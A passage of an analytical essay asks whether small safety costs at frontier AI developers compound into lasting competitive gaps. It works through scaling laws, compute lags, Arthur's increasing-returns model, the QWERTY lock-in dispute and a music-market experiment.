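# Increasing returns, reinvestment and lock-in: whether small safety costs grow into large gaps between AI developers

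## Safety costs and the argument that they compound

Companies that build the most capable AI models spend some of their money, computing power and time on making them safer. A rival that skips this work keeps those resources. The careful company may then trail by a fixed distance, or its small disadvantage may compound, so that it falls further behind with each new model. Much in AI governance depends on which happens, because a company that expects to lose the market by being cautious has little reason to be cautious alone. Mills reported in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (2026) that some industry insiders already doubt that anyone can reconcile the AI race with safety.

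Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, are companies that train AI models at or near the best capability available at the time. They first run experiments to learn which designs and data work. Then they do a final training run, in which thousands of specialised chips adjust the model's internal numbers for weeks or months, and sell access to the resulting model. Training a model and answering customers' requests both use computing power, known as compute.

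Anthropic disclosed its finances in October 2026, when it filed to sell shares to the public. In the first half of the year it took in $16.3 billion, fourteen times as much as a year earlier, and had operating expenses of about $17 billion, as Franzen reported in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (2026). Computing and infrastructure accounted for $8.95 billion of the expenses and staff for $3.15 billion. Four fifths of the revenue came from customers who pay for what they use, many of them without a long-term commitment. Anthropic's own commitments last much longer, and one equipment lease alone requires about $125 billion in rent over five years. Investors cover the gap between this short-term revenue and the long-term bills. Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still holds $131 billion, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). It is therefore paying for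 the chips that will train later models with money from customers who can leave soon and investors who can change their minds.

A safety cost, which researchers also call an alignment tax, is whatever a developer gives up in money, compute, time or product appeal to make its AI safer. Some safety work also improves the product, so sensible rivals would do it anyway. For example, a coding assistant that does not delete its user's files is safer and sells better. Allan Dafoe, a scholar of AI governance, therefore suggests that in discussions of competition "safety" should mean only the part that does not improve performance.

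The most obvious safety cost is extra compute. Anthropic runs classifiers alongside its models, programs that watch conversations and block those that would help someone make, for instance, a chemical weapon, and every check uses compute. Safety can also slow research, because Anthropic's safety teams run experiments on compute that could have gone into making the next model more capable. Delay is another cost. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that OpenAI paused some of its frontier training in August 2026, while Anthropic saw no need to pause. A model whose training stops for a month is likely to come out about a month late.

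A developer can also turn business away. Anthropic refused a term that would have let the US government use its models for any lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump announced an order barring Anthropic's products from the whole federal government, and the Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk, as Nolan recounts in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September.

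The effect of extra safety compute on capability progress also depends on where that compute comes from. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models a developer that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. In this model, extra safety compute delays new capabilities if it comes out of capability research, but not if it comes out of the customers' share. However, Gan assumes that the developer's compute is committed in advance, so serving fewer customers does not reduce the compute it has later. Without that assumption, taking compute from customers can also slow research, because the lost revenue can leave the developer with less compute.

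### How large the costs are

*Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025), by the blogger Scott Alexander, gives a low estimate of what the main safety bills then under discussion in the United States would cost developers. The bills would require the largest developers to disclose a safety policy, test whether their models can help with mass-casualty attacks, and report bad results to the government. Two nonprofits, METR and Apollo Research, already do similar tests on budgets that Alexander guesses at $5 million and $15 million a year, so he allows $25 million for a company to do the same. That is at most 0.1 percent of GPT-6's likely training cost of $25 to $75 billion. People at AI companies told him that most of the burden would come from complexity, personnel and delay, and suggested 1 percent of training costs instead. Further rules requiring outside audits and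 location checks on chips might add another 1 percent.

The training cost used to calculate this percentage is uncertain. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final training runs took about $500 million of the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. One percent of "training costs" that year could have meant $5 million without the experiments or $50 million with them. Alexander's price for GPT-6 also looks too high. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts OpenAI's total compute commitment for 2026 at about $50 billion. If final training runs took a tenth of that, $25 million of testing would be 0.5 percent of their cost, and the tenfold allowance for staff and delay would raise the total to 5 percent.

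A larger difficulty is applying the estimate to competing companies. Alexander asked whether regulation would erase America's lead over China, and he concluded that a tenfold advantage in compute would shrink to about 9.8. A law that binds every large American developer does little to change the gaps between them. Those gaps depend on safety work that one developer chooses to do and another does not, and the figures for voluntary work vary widely.

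The first generation of Anthropic's classifiers, from 2025, raised compute costs by 23.7 percent. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a replacement that adds about 1 percent. Most of the saving came from screening all traffic with a probe that needs very little compute, because it reuses calculations the model makes anyway, and passing only suspicious exchanges to a classifier that needs more. Refusals of harmless requests fell by 87 percent, to 0.05 percent, so the safeguards also took less away from the product's appeal. Neither compute figure includes the research behind the classifiers or the 1,700 hours testers spent attacking the new system. A developer can also add new safeguards faster than it reduces the compute that old ones need. For example, OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 percent to compute, by the company's own account in Constantin's report,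 and that figure excludes any losses from the pause in training.

The best figure for research covers a single week. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that safety work used about 6 percent of the company's research and development compute between 13 and 20 July 2026. That figure excludes salaries. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, counted roughly 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 percent. Her total combines some 200 people at OpenAI with two or three at xAI, and a headcount omits engineers who spend part of their week on safety. Publications are an even less reliable guide. Finke, in *How much of AI labs' research is safety*, had a language model sort 378 posts and papers by title and found that Anthropic's safety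 share was falling. But readers pointed out that he had missed the company's separate alignment blog and that developers seldom publish the research that improves their best models.

The cost of refusing business is the hardest to estimate. Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 percent of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (2026). For the first half of the year alone, that would be $0.8 to $1.1 billion, which a less strict seller might keep. The estimate includes breaches unrelated to safety, and it cannot include customers who never signed up because of the rules.

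A developer that goes well beyond what the law requires probably spends at least 1 to 2 percent of its compute on safety, and an estimate of 5 to 20 percent is easier to defend. Its disadvantage is smaller than that share, because its rivals spend something on safety too.

### The argument in five premises

Dafoe's account of competitive pressure helps to explain why a few percent might matter. In his account, competitive pressure is how much extra investment in winning raises a developer's chance of winning when a rival's investment is held fixed. The pressure is low if luck decides the race, so a developer can spend on safety at little risk. It is also low for a developer so far ahead or behind that effort makes no difference. It is high when rivals are closely matched and investment reliably improves performance. Under high pressure, some competitors drop out, and those who stay put more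 into winning and less into everything else they value.

Economists model some contests by setting the chance of winning at x^r / (x^r + y^r), where x and y are the two investments and r measures how reliably investment decides the outcome. Two equal rivals each have a 50 percent chance. If one moves 2 percent of its investment into safety, its chance falls to 49.5 percent when r is 1, and to about 45 percent when r is 10. If a competitor with a tenfold lead moves the same share, its chance falls only from 90.9 to 90.7 percent when r is 1. We can therefore infer little about closer rivals such as OpenAI and Anthropic from Alexander's reassurance about America and China.

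The slope describes a single race. For the cost to compound, the result of one race has to change the odds in the next, and that takes a longer argument:

1. Safety costs something that rivals can avoid.
2. The cost lowers the quality of the developer's model or delays it.
3. A worse or later model brings in less revenue, outside capital or user data, or slows the developer's own research.
4. Those losses leave the developer with less to put into its next model.
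5. This feedback outruns catch-up, the part of a lead that followers recover by imitation, hiring and published research.

The conclusion that a small safety cost grows into a large gap depends on all five premises. If the losses never carry over to the next model, the careful developer stays a fixed distance behind, and if catch-up is faster than the feedback, the gap levels off at a modest size. The table lists the later sections that test each premise.

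| Premise | Sections that test it |
|---|---|
| 1. Rivals can avoid the cost | Reputation for reliability as a return to care |
| 2. The cost lowers quality or delays the model | What a constant compute penalty does to model capability; Whether a delayed release becomes a permanent loss |
| 3. Lower quality reduces revenue, capital, data or research speed | Whether demand concentrates on the best model; Funding that follows a developer's rank; User data as an advantage; AI models that speed up their developer's own research |
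| 4. The losses feed into the next model | The loop from revenue to compute to better models |
| 5. The feedback outruns catch-up | Increasing returns, path dependence and lock-in defined; Switching costs and customer lock-in; How often leaders are overtaken and followers catch up |

Developers often behave as if they accepted the argument. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their models but gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*. The index's reviewers also found that the same four had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company will slow down only if the whole industry does, and that it will lose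 to its rivals unless its models speed up its own research. This behaviour is weak evidence that safety costs compound, because defence contracts are attractive for their own sake and a company may fear compounding losses that would never have happened.

### The case that small costs vanish in the noise

Sceptics can accept that safety costs something and still doubt that the effect will be detectable in a market whose leaders change often. Anthropic came first in the Future of Life Institute's index, with a C+, in the same year that its half-year revenue grew fourteenfold. Growth then slowed to 45 percent over the third quarter. Mowshowitz attributes this largely to several models that users disliked and a strong release from OpenAI, though he notes that some people blame the season. Nobody can tell from one company's results what it would have earned with no safety spending, but a cost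 of 2 percent looks trivial beside swings of this size. Alexander argues similarly that, for nations, decisions about chip exports matter far more than safety rules, even if the rules cost ten times what he thinks. A permissive export policy, he says, could cut America's advantage in newly added compute from as much as thirtyfold to about twofold.

Suppose caution lowers a developer's relative position by 2 percent with every model generation, while luck typically moves that position 20 percent up or down, independently each time. After n generations, the total loss from caution is 2n percent and the typical effect of luck is 20√n percent, so the loss from caution takes 100 generations to match the effect of luck.

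A feedback loop that enlarges a small handicap also enlarges the effects of luck, so adding feedback does not make the argument sound. If every generation multiplied the existing gap by 1.5, the accumulated handicap would never exceed about 22 percent of the typical effect of luck, and early luck would mostly decide who led.

The careful developer would still have worse odds than its rival. If luck follows a bell curve, a handicap of that relative size gives it about a 41 percent chance of ending up ahead, compared with 50 percent if the two were equal. The result is also very sensitive to the size of the safety cost. If the cost were 20 percent instead of 2, the overhead that OpenAI reports for its monitoring, the chance would drop to about 1 percent. These calculations leave out catch-up, and they wrongly treat a percentage of compute as the same percentage of capability.

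## What a constant compute penalty does to model capability

Giving up 10 percent of its compute makes a developer's model worse, but not by 10 percent. The size of the loss depends on how capability rises with compute, which researchers have measured since 2020. To keep the calculation simple, we first ignore feedback and assume that a weaker model earns as much revenue as a stronger one and leaves its developer with as much compute for the next model.

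### Scaling laws

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a vast body of text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and the training strengthens whatever led to success. Researchers measure pretraining by its loss, the average error of the predictions. The error for each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). The loss is 0.69 if the model always gives the right token a 50 percent chance, and 0.11 if it always gives it a 90 percent chance.

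In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues reported that loss falls in a regular way as models, training data and compute grow. Two years later Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues showed that developers get the most from their compute by increasing model size and data together. For a developer that does so, the scaling law is

L = E + a·C^(−α)

Here L is the loss and C is the training compute. E is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes, because text is never fully predictable. The rest, a·C^(−α), is the reducible loss, and α measures how quickly it falls as compute grows. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (Hao and Merrill, 2026) lists published estimates of separate exponents for model size, p, and for data, q. If compute is proportional to model size times data, then α = pq / (p + q). Hoffmann's estimates of 0.34 and 0.28 give an α of 0.15, and the other estimates give values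 between 0.10 and 0.18.

If a safety cost takes a share τ of one developer's compute, leaving it with (1−τ)C, its reducible loss becomes a·C^(−α)·(1−τ)^(−α). The last factor does not contain C, so this developer's reducible loss is higher than its rival's by the same percentage at every scale. With α at 0.15 and τ at 10 percent, the factor is 0.9^(−0.15), or 1.016, so the reducible loss is 1.6 percent higher. The absolute gap shrinks over time as the reducible loss shrinks, halving each time both developers increase their compute a hundredfold.

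### From lost compute to lost time

A percentage of loss is hard to interpret, so it helps to convert the penalty into a time lag. If both developers' compute grows by a factor of G each year, the careful one always has the compute that its rival had slightly earlier. The lag in years is

−ln(1−τ) / ln G

If compute grows fourfold a year, a 2 percent compute penalty puts a developer about 5 days behind, a 10 percent penalty 28 days, and a 50 percent penalty six months.

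Fourfold growth is a reasonable figure for physical compute alone. Better algorithms also let a developer reach the same ability with less computation, and these gains multiply those from extra chips. Effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for algorithmic efficiency, therefore grows faster. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that training an image classifier to a fixed standard took 44 times less computation in 2019 than in 2012, so efficiency doubled every 16 months. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put the efficiency gain at about threefold a year.

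A later estimate of algorithmic progress is higher still. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability number. The best models gained 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. To separate the effect of algorithms from that of compute, the paper compares models of different sizes within each generation of Meta's Llama models, where the training recipe stays the same. Capability rose by 0.168 units each time compute grew by a factor of 2.72 (the base of natural logarithms). The progress that compute growth did not explain implied that algorithms became about six times as efficient each year, though estimates ranged from no gain to fiftyfold.

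Dividing 0.55 by 0.168 gives 3.27 for ln G, so effective compute grew about 26-fold a year. At that pace, a 10 percent compute penalty means a lag of 12 days. The slope differs between Llama generations, and using the lowest or highest value would change the lag to 8 or 14 days.

| Share of compute lost | Rise in reducible loss | Lag at fourfold growth | Lag at 26-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.3% | 5 days | 2 days |
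| 10% | 1.6% | 28 days | 12 days |
| 17% | 2.8% | 48 days | 20 days |
| 50% | 11% | 6 months | 77 days |

The 17 percent row corresponds to the 20 percent overhead that OpenAI reports for its monitoring. If that overhead applies to everything a developer runs, work that once took 100 units of compute now takes 120, so the developer has effectively lost a sixth of its compute.

Progress has probably sped up since those growth rates were measured. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. If the whole frontier moved at that speed, the lags would halve again. The careful developer would need fewer days to reach its rival's current level, but the capability gap between them on any given day would stay the same.

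These lags assume that both developers benefit equally from new algorithms, but many algorithms help more in larger training runs, so a developer with less compute may also gain less from them. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers for mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the model works on each token. The design might make training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. If efficiency rose smoothly between those points, losing 10 percent of physical compute would mean losing about 11 percent of effective compute, a slightly larger but still constant penalty.

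### Whether a small loss gap can hide a large gap in ability

In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of its models since GPT-3.5. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers use loss to compare their progress and set shared safety standards. The published figures are a reason not to rely on loss alone. According to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later stages of training.

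Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and also published its loss curve. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. Reinforcement learning can therefore produce large differences in ability that do not show up in the loss. If a developer saved compute for safety by cutting reinforcement learning, its loss would not change.

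The time it takes to close a given loss gap also changes. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) show in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. A gap of 0.01 would have taken more than five months to close at the old rate and takes about three weeks at the new one. Progress in measured capabilities did not speed up nearly as much.

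Benchmark scores are a more direct test. Ho and colleagues' slope implies that 10 percent less compute lowers capability by 0.018 units, or about 0.4 points on the stretched version of the scale that Epoch AI publishes. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro 154 points and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in the same month of 2025, 150. A developer would have to lose almost two thirds of its compute to fall four points behind for that reason alone. The uncertainty about a single model is also far larger than 0.4 points (GPT-5.2 scored 152, with a range from 149 to 157), so comparing two models on this index could not reveal a 10 percent compute penalty.

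Users making ordinary requests might not notice even much larger gaps. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) looks at a ranking in which people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote each. In September 2024, the top model had about a 52 percent chance of beating the second and a 57 percent chance of beating the fifth.

A compute penalty could matter more on long tasks, where one mistake can ruin hours of work. If a model makes a fatal error in 1 percent of steps, and this rate rises in proportion to reducible loss, a 10 percent compute penalty would raise the rate to 1.016 percent and lower the chance of finishing a 100-step task from 36.6 to 36.0 percent. On a 500-step task, the careful developer's model would succeed about 8 percent less often than its rival's, but both would fail more than 99 percent of the time.

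The measured effect is larger than this example suggests. Ho and colleagues relate their capability number to the time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a person. A model trained with 10 percent less compute has a time horizon about 6 percent shorter, so if its rival could do eight-hour tasks, it could do tasks of about seven and a half hours. Halving the compute shortens the horizon by about 35 percent. Both figures combine data from models released by 2025 with a slope from Llama models that predate reasoning training, so they may not hold for 2026 models.

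A small gap can be decisive when a customer needs a model that meets a threshold, such as being able to do a particular eight-hour job. A 6 percent shorter time horizon can then make the careful developer's model useless for that job. Without feedback, this disadvantage lasts only until the careful developer reaches the same level, about 12 days later at 26-fold growth. The lag is the same whether we measure loss, benchmark scores or time horizons, because it is the time between the two developers reaching the same point.

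### When the lag grows

The lag is constant only if the share of compute lost and the growth rate are constant. The share lost could rise, because more capable models may need more testing and monitoring. At 26-fold growth, an increase from 2 to 20 percent would raise the lag from 2 to 25 days, and the lag would stay at 25 days if the share stopped rising. The lag would grow without limit only if the share left for capability kept shrinking towards zero. If that remaining share halved every year, the careful developer would fall another 77 days behind each year. Tests that cost a fixed $25 million, as in Alexander's estimate, would instead take a smaller share as budgets grow.

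The growth rate could also fall. If both developers' training budgets stopped growing, only better algorithms could make up for the lost compute. With algorithms improving sixfold a year, the lag from a 10 percent compute penalty would be 22 days instead of 12. If algorithms stopped improving as well, the careful developer would never reach its rival's level. In Hao and Merrill's model, however, a developer that has run out of data can give up some compute without making its AI worse, because quality depends on whichever is scarcer, model size or data.

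Hao and Merrill also let the developer choose its training budget. In one version of their model, the most profitable model size and amount of data both rise roughly in proportion to the computation that a dollar buys. If safety made each dollar buy 10 percent less computation, the developer would choose a model about 10 percent smaller and use about 10 percent less data. Its training compute would then fall by about 19 percent, a penalty nearly twice as large but still constant.

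So far the safety cost has been a level cost, which removes a fixed share of resources. A rate cost instead lowers the speed at which a developer improves, for example by taking compute from the experiments that lead to better algorithms. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

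A developer that moves 10 percent of its research compute into safety improves its algorithms 4.6 percent more slowly. By Ho and colleagues' figures, algorithms provide just over half of yearly progress, so the developer falls about nine days further behind every year. After 15 months, this lag exceeds the one caused by a 10 percent cut in training compute, and after five years it reaches 46 days. At Anthropic's measured share of about 6 percent, a developer would fall about 5 days further behind a rival that spends nothing on safety each year, or 12 days if the same share of its researchers' time also went to safety.

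Whether such a lag grows forever depends on how quickly research becomes harder. The calculation above assumes that progress depends only on current effort. Suppose instead that a developer's algorithmic efficiency depends on all the research it has ever done, raised to a power r, which Davidson uses to describe how steeply the returns to research diminish. A developer that always does 10 percent less research than its rival would then have 0.9^r times its rival's efficiency on every date. If r is 1, its efficiency stays 10 percent lower. The penalty then reduces the level of efficiency but not its growth rate, because the slower developer still has easier improvements left to find. This result could fail if better models speed up their developer's own research.

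Evidence from Anthropic suggests that research speed has become more important than the size of training runs. Most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. Kaplan credits rapid algorithmic progress, according to Radar Digital. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that his colleague Sam McCandlish also attributes much of the recent gain to algorithms but says compute remains an important foundation for AI research. If algorithms provided nine tenths of progress instead of about half, moving 10 percent of research compute into safety would set a developer back 15 days a year instead of nine.

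However, 10 percent of research compute is much more than 10 percent of a training run. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took about $500 million of OpenAI's $5 billion in research compute in 2024. Taking $50 million a year from those runs would have cut them by 10 percent and caused a lag of about 12 days. Taking it from the other $4.5 billion would have slowed algorithmic progress by only 0.5 percent, or about one day a year. Even if algorithms provided nine tenths of progress, that lag would take seven years to reach 12 days. A developer that wants safety work to cause the least delay should therefore take the compute from its experiments first, even though the resulting lag may keep growing.

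## Increasing returns, path dependence and lock-in defined

The lags calculated so far leave out feedback from one model to the next. Economists use three terms for markets where such feedback matters. A market has increasing returns if being ahead, or being larger, makes the next gain easier. It is path-dependent if the outcome depends on the order of early events and not only on the merits of the competitors. Lock-in occurs when replacing the incumbent with an equal or better rival would cost more than anyone is willing to pay.

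The width of railway track illustrates all three. The British engineer George Stephenson chose 4 feet 8.5 inches for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830, because he knew that width from a mining tramway, as Puffert explains in *Path Dependence*. A rival team for the same contract wanted 5 feet 6 inches, so choosing a different engineer could have changed the width of railways around the world. Builders of new lines copied the width of the lines they were joining so that trains could run straight through, and each line built this way gave later builders more reason to do the same. More than half the world's railways now use Stephenson's width. Many engineers would choose a wider track today but do not think the gains would justify the cost of converting existing track.

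The three properties can also occur separately. If all buyers have the same tastes, increasing returns lead them all to choose the product that starts out more attractive, regardless of the order in which they arrive. A long contract can lock in a customer without increasing returns.

A firm has economies of scale when its average cost falls as its current output grows. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that the compute to train Google's Gemini Ultra cost $130 million in 2023. That is $130 per customer with one million customers and $13 with ten million. A rival that gained as many customers tomorrow could spread its costs just as thinly, so economies of scale do not by themselves depend on history.

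Learning by doing depends on history, because the improvement comes from what a producer or its customers have already done. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) gives the example of supersonic aircraft, which improved rapidly once the first designs had spent time in the air. In his foreword to Arthur's book, Kenneth Arrow stresses the difference between learning over time and the static advantages of size.

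A network effect makes a product more valuable to each user as more people use it. Owners of video recorders, for example, benefit when their friends' machines play the same tapes. A first-mover advantage is whatever a company gains by being early, and it may not last. Sony launched its Betamax recorder in 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. Then the rival VHS format arrived with longer recording times and outsold Betamax within months, as the economists Liebowitz and Margolis recount in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*.

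### Arthur's model of competing technologies

The economist Alfred Marshall suggested in 1890 that if every firm in an industry had increasing returns, the first to make a good start would end up in control of the industry, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur*. Marshall could not say which firm that would be. In Arthur's model, published in its final form in 1989, chance determines which firm gets the good start.

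Two technologies, A and B, compete for a long line of buyers. Each buyer chooses once, when his old equipment wears out, and keeps what he chose. Half the buyers, the R-types, naturally prefer A, and the other half, the S-types, prefer B. They arrive in random order. Every past adoption of a technology raises its payoff to the next buyer. With some invented numbers, the payoffs are:

| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
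|---|---|---|
| R-type buyer | 10 + 0.2 × past adopters of A | 8.1 + 0.2 × past adopters of B |
| S-type buyer | 8.1 + 0.2 × past adopters of A | 10 + 0.2 × past adopters of B |

At first each buyer follows his own taste, so A's lead rises or falls by one with equal odds at each arrival. This is called a random walk. Suppose A gets 10 adopters ahead. The next S-type buyer still has a taste for B worth 1.9, but A's larger following is now worth 2.0, so he chooses A. From then on both types choose A, and its lead can only grow. The same happens in reverse if B gets 10 ahead. These two leads are called absorbing barriers because the random walk ends when it reaches either one.

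A technology's chance of winning is its distance from the barrier where it loses, divided by the distance between the two barriers. Here the chance is 10/20, or 50 percent. On average, the market locks in after 100 buyers have chosen.

Suppose the maker of A now spends something on safety that lowers A's payoff to every buyer by 0.2, which is 2 percent of the 10 that the first R-type buyer would have received. An S-type buyer will then switch to A only when A leads by 11 customers, while an R-type buyer will switch to B when B leads by 9. A's chance of winning falls to 9/20, or 45 percent, the same as if B had started with one customer.

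Without increasing returns, R-type buyers would still prefer A at 9.8 to B at 8.1, and A's maker would keep half the market despite the safety cost. With increasing returns, the safety cost lowers the maker's chance of winning all later buyers by a modest five points, to 45 percent, and leaves a 55 percent chance of winning none. Abandoning safety after losing would not help, because once another 100 buyers have chosen B, even an R-type buyer gets 20.1 more from B than from A, and removing the safety cost would narrow that gap by only 0.2. Arthur likewise concludes that a small government subsidy cannot revive the losing technology and that a large one can drive out the winner.

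In this model, stronger increasing returns hardly affect A's chance of winning. If each adoption adds 0.4 instead of 0.2, the market locks in after about 30 buyers instead of 100, but A's chance is still 45 percent. The strength of buyers' preferences matters much more. If each type's taste for its favourite is worth only 0.5 instead of 1.9, the same safety cost lowers A's chance to 33 percent. A small safety cost is therefore a bigger disadvantage when the competing products are close substitutes, as the leading AI models often are for ordinary requests.

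The odds also depend on when the cost starts to lose customers. In Arthur's model it changes nobody's choice until one side is close to winning. In a real market some buyers are almost indifferent, and a small cost would lose a few of them from the first day. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* extends the calculation to unequal odds. If A attracts 49 percent of early buyers and either side needs a lead of b to win, A's chance is

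1 / (1 + (51/49)^b)

This is 40 percent if b is 10, but less than 2 percent if b is 100, because a persistent handicap has time to outweigh luck in a long contest. A careful developer with a slightly less attractive product would therefore do better in a market that locks in early, although the winner would be close to random.

Three of Arthur's assumptions fit AI badly. His buyers can never switch, whereas most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay for what they use. Nobody in the model can cut prices to attract early buyers. Payoffs also keep rising with adoption, without limit. Arthur notes that two technologies can share the market if their payoffs eventually level off. In the example, if each technology stopped improving after five adoptions, earlier adoptions would never add more than 1.0 to its payoff. That is too little to change any buyer's choice, so the maker of A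 could pay for safety and keep every R-type buyer.

### The dispute over the typewriter keyboard

The best-known case of supposed lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), the economic historian Paul David argued that it became the standard through an early accident. Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, had rearranged an alphabetical keyboard in the early 1870s to stop the metal arms that carried the letters from jamming. In 1880 there were only about 5,000 of these machines in the United States, and rival designs soon appeared that could not jam in the same way. But when touch typing spread in the late 1880s, its teachers used QWERTY. Offices then bought QWERTY machines because typists knew the layout, which gave new typists more reason to learn it.

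David named three conditions that together caused the lock-in. Typists' skills had to match their machines, the system became cheaper to use as more people adopted it, and typists could not easily recover what they had invested in learning. Typists could not cheaply retrain, but rival manufacturers could cheaply change their keyboards, so between 1895 and 1905 the manufacturers gave in and offered QWERTY. David concluded that competition had pushed the industry "prematurely into standardization on the wrong system". As evidence that the system was wrong, he cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which typists who retrained on August Dvorak's 1932 keyboard repaid the cost within ten days of full-time work.

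Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. According to Puffert, they showed that the Navy's experiments were unreliable and cited studies that put Dvorak's advantage at 2 to 6 percent at most, too little to pay for retraining. Donald Norman, a leading ergonomics expert, puts it at about 10 percent. Puffert also points out that they never answered David's account of the typing schools. The evidence that adopting QWERTY was a large, avoidable mistake is therefore weak, but David may still be right about how QWERTY won.

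In a recent reply, *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Galbraith and Kay (2025) question whether QWERTY's original design was an accident. Sholes's machine jammed when a typist struck letters whose arms hung side by side. In Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*, such pairs occur 146 times with QWERTY and would occur 2,358 times with Dvorak's layout. QWERTY was thus an excellent solution for the machine of 1873. This explains its early success better than it explains its survival on machines that cannot jam.

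Liebowitz and Margolis also divide path dependence into three degrees. In the first degree, early choices have lasting effects but nobody ends up worse off. In the second, people later regret the outcome but could not have known better at the time. In the third, a better outcome was known and feasible, but the market still did not reach it. They consider only the third degree a market failure and doubt that it is common, because people who can see a better outcome have reason to bring it about.

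They illustrate this with another of Arthur's examples, in which all buyers are alike. A's payoff starts at 10 and rises by 1 with every ten adoptions, while B's starts at 4 and rises by 3. Every buyer chooses A, although B's payoff would be higher after 30 adoptions. But an owner of B could pay early buyers to choose it and recover the money from later ones. A hundred adopters of A would gain about 1,500 in total and a hundred adopters of B nearly 1,900, so B's owner could afford to outbid A's owner.

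David (1997), in *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics*, replied that the three degrees are of limited use to historians and misleading for policy. Puffert adds that they leave out how rewards are divided between winners and losers. This omission matters for AI safety. Suppose two AI models are equally useful to customers, and the less careful developer wins the market by luck. Customers lose nothing, so economists who considered only customers would see harmless, first-degree path dependence. But the careful developer has lost its business, and the public bears more risk.

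The remedy that Liebowitz and Margolis describe, in which the owner of a better product outbids rivals with early discounts, may not help the careful developer either. It works only if buyers will eventually pay for what makes the product better. Much of the benefit of AI safety goes to people who are not customers, such as the potential victims of an attack, so the developer cannot charge for that benefit to recover the discounts. If skipping safety work makes a rival more profitable, that rival can offer larger discounts.

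### A market that ran eight times

Historical cases cannot show how often a different early accident would have produced a different winner, because each history happens once. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts avoided this problem by running several copies of the same market. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by unknown bands. Participants could listen to a song, rate it and then download it.

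One group saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers used each song's share of downloads in this group to measure its quality. The other participants also saw how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly assigned each of these participants to one of eight separate "worlds", each with its own download counts starting at zero. In the first experiment, the songs appeared in random order on a grid. In the second, they appeared in a single column with the most popular at the top, which made popularity harder to ignore.

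In both experiments, all eight worlds had more unequal results than the group that chose independently. A song's success also varied more from one world to another than between random halves of the independent group. Both effects were larger in the second experiment. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. *Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, reversed the popularity figures. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, though the reversal did not last for the market as a whole.

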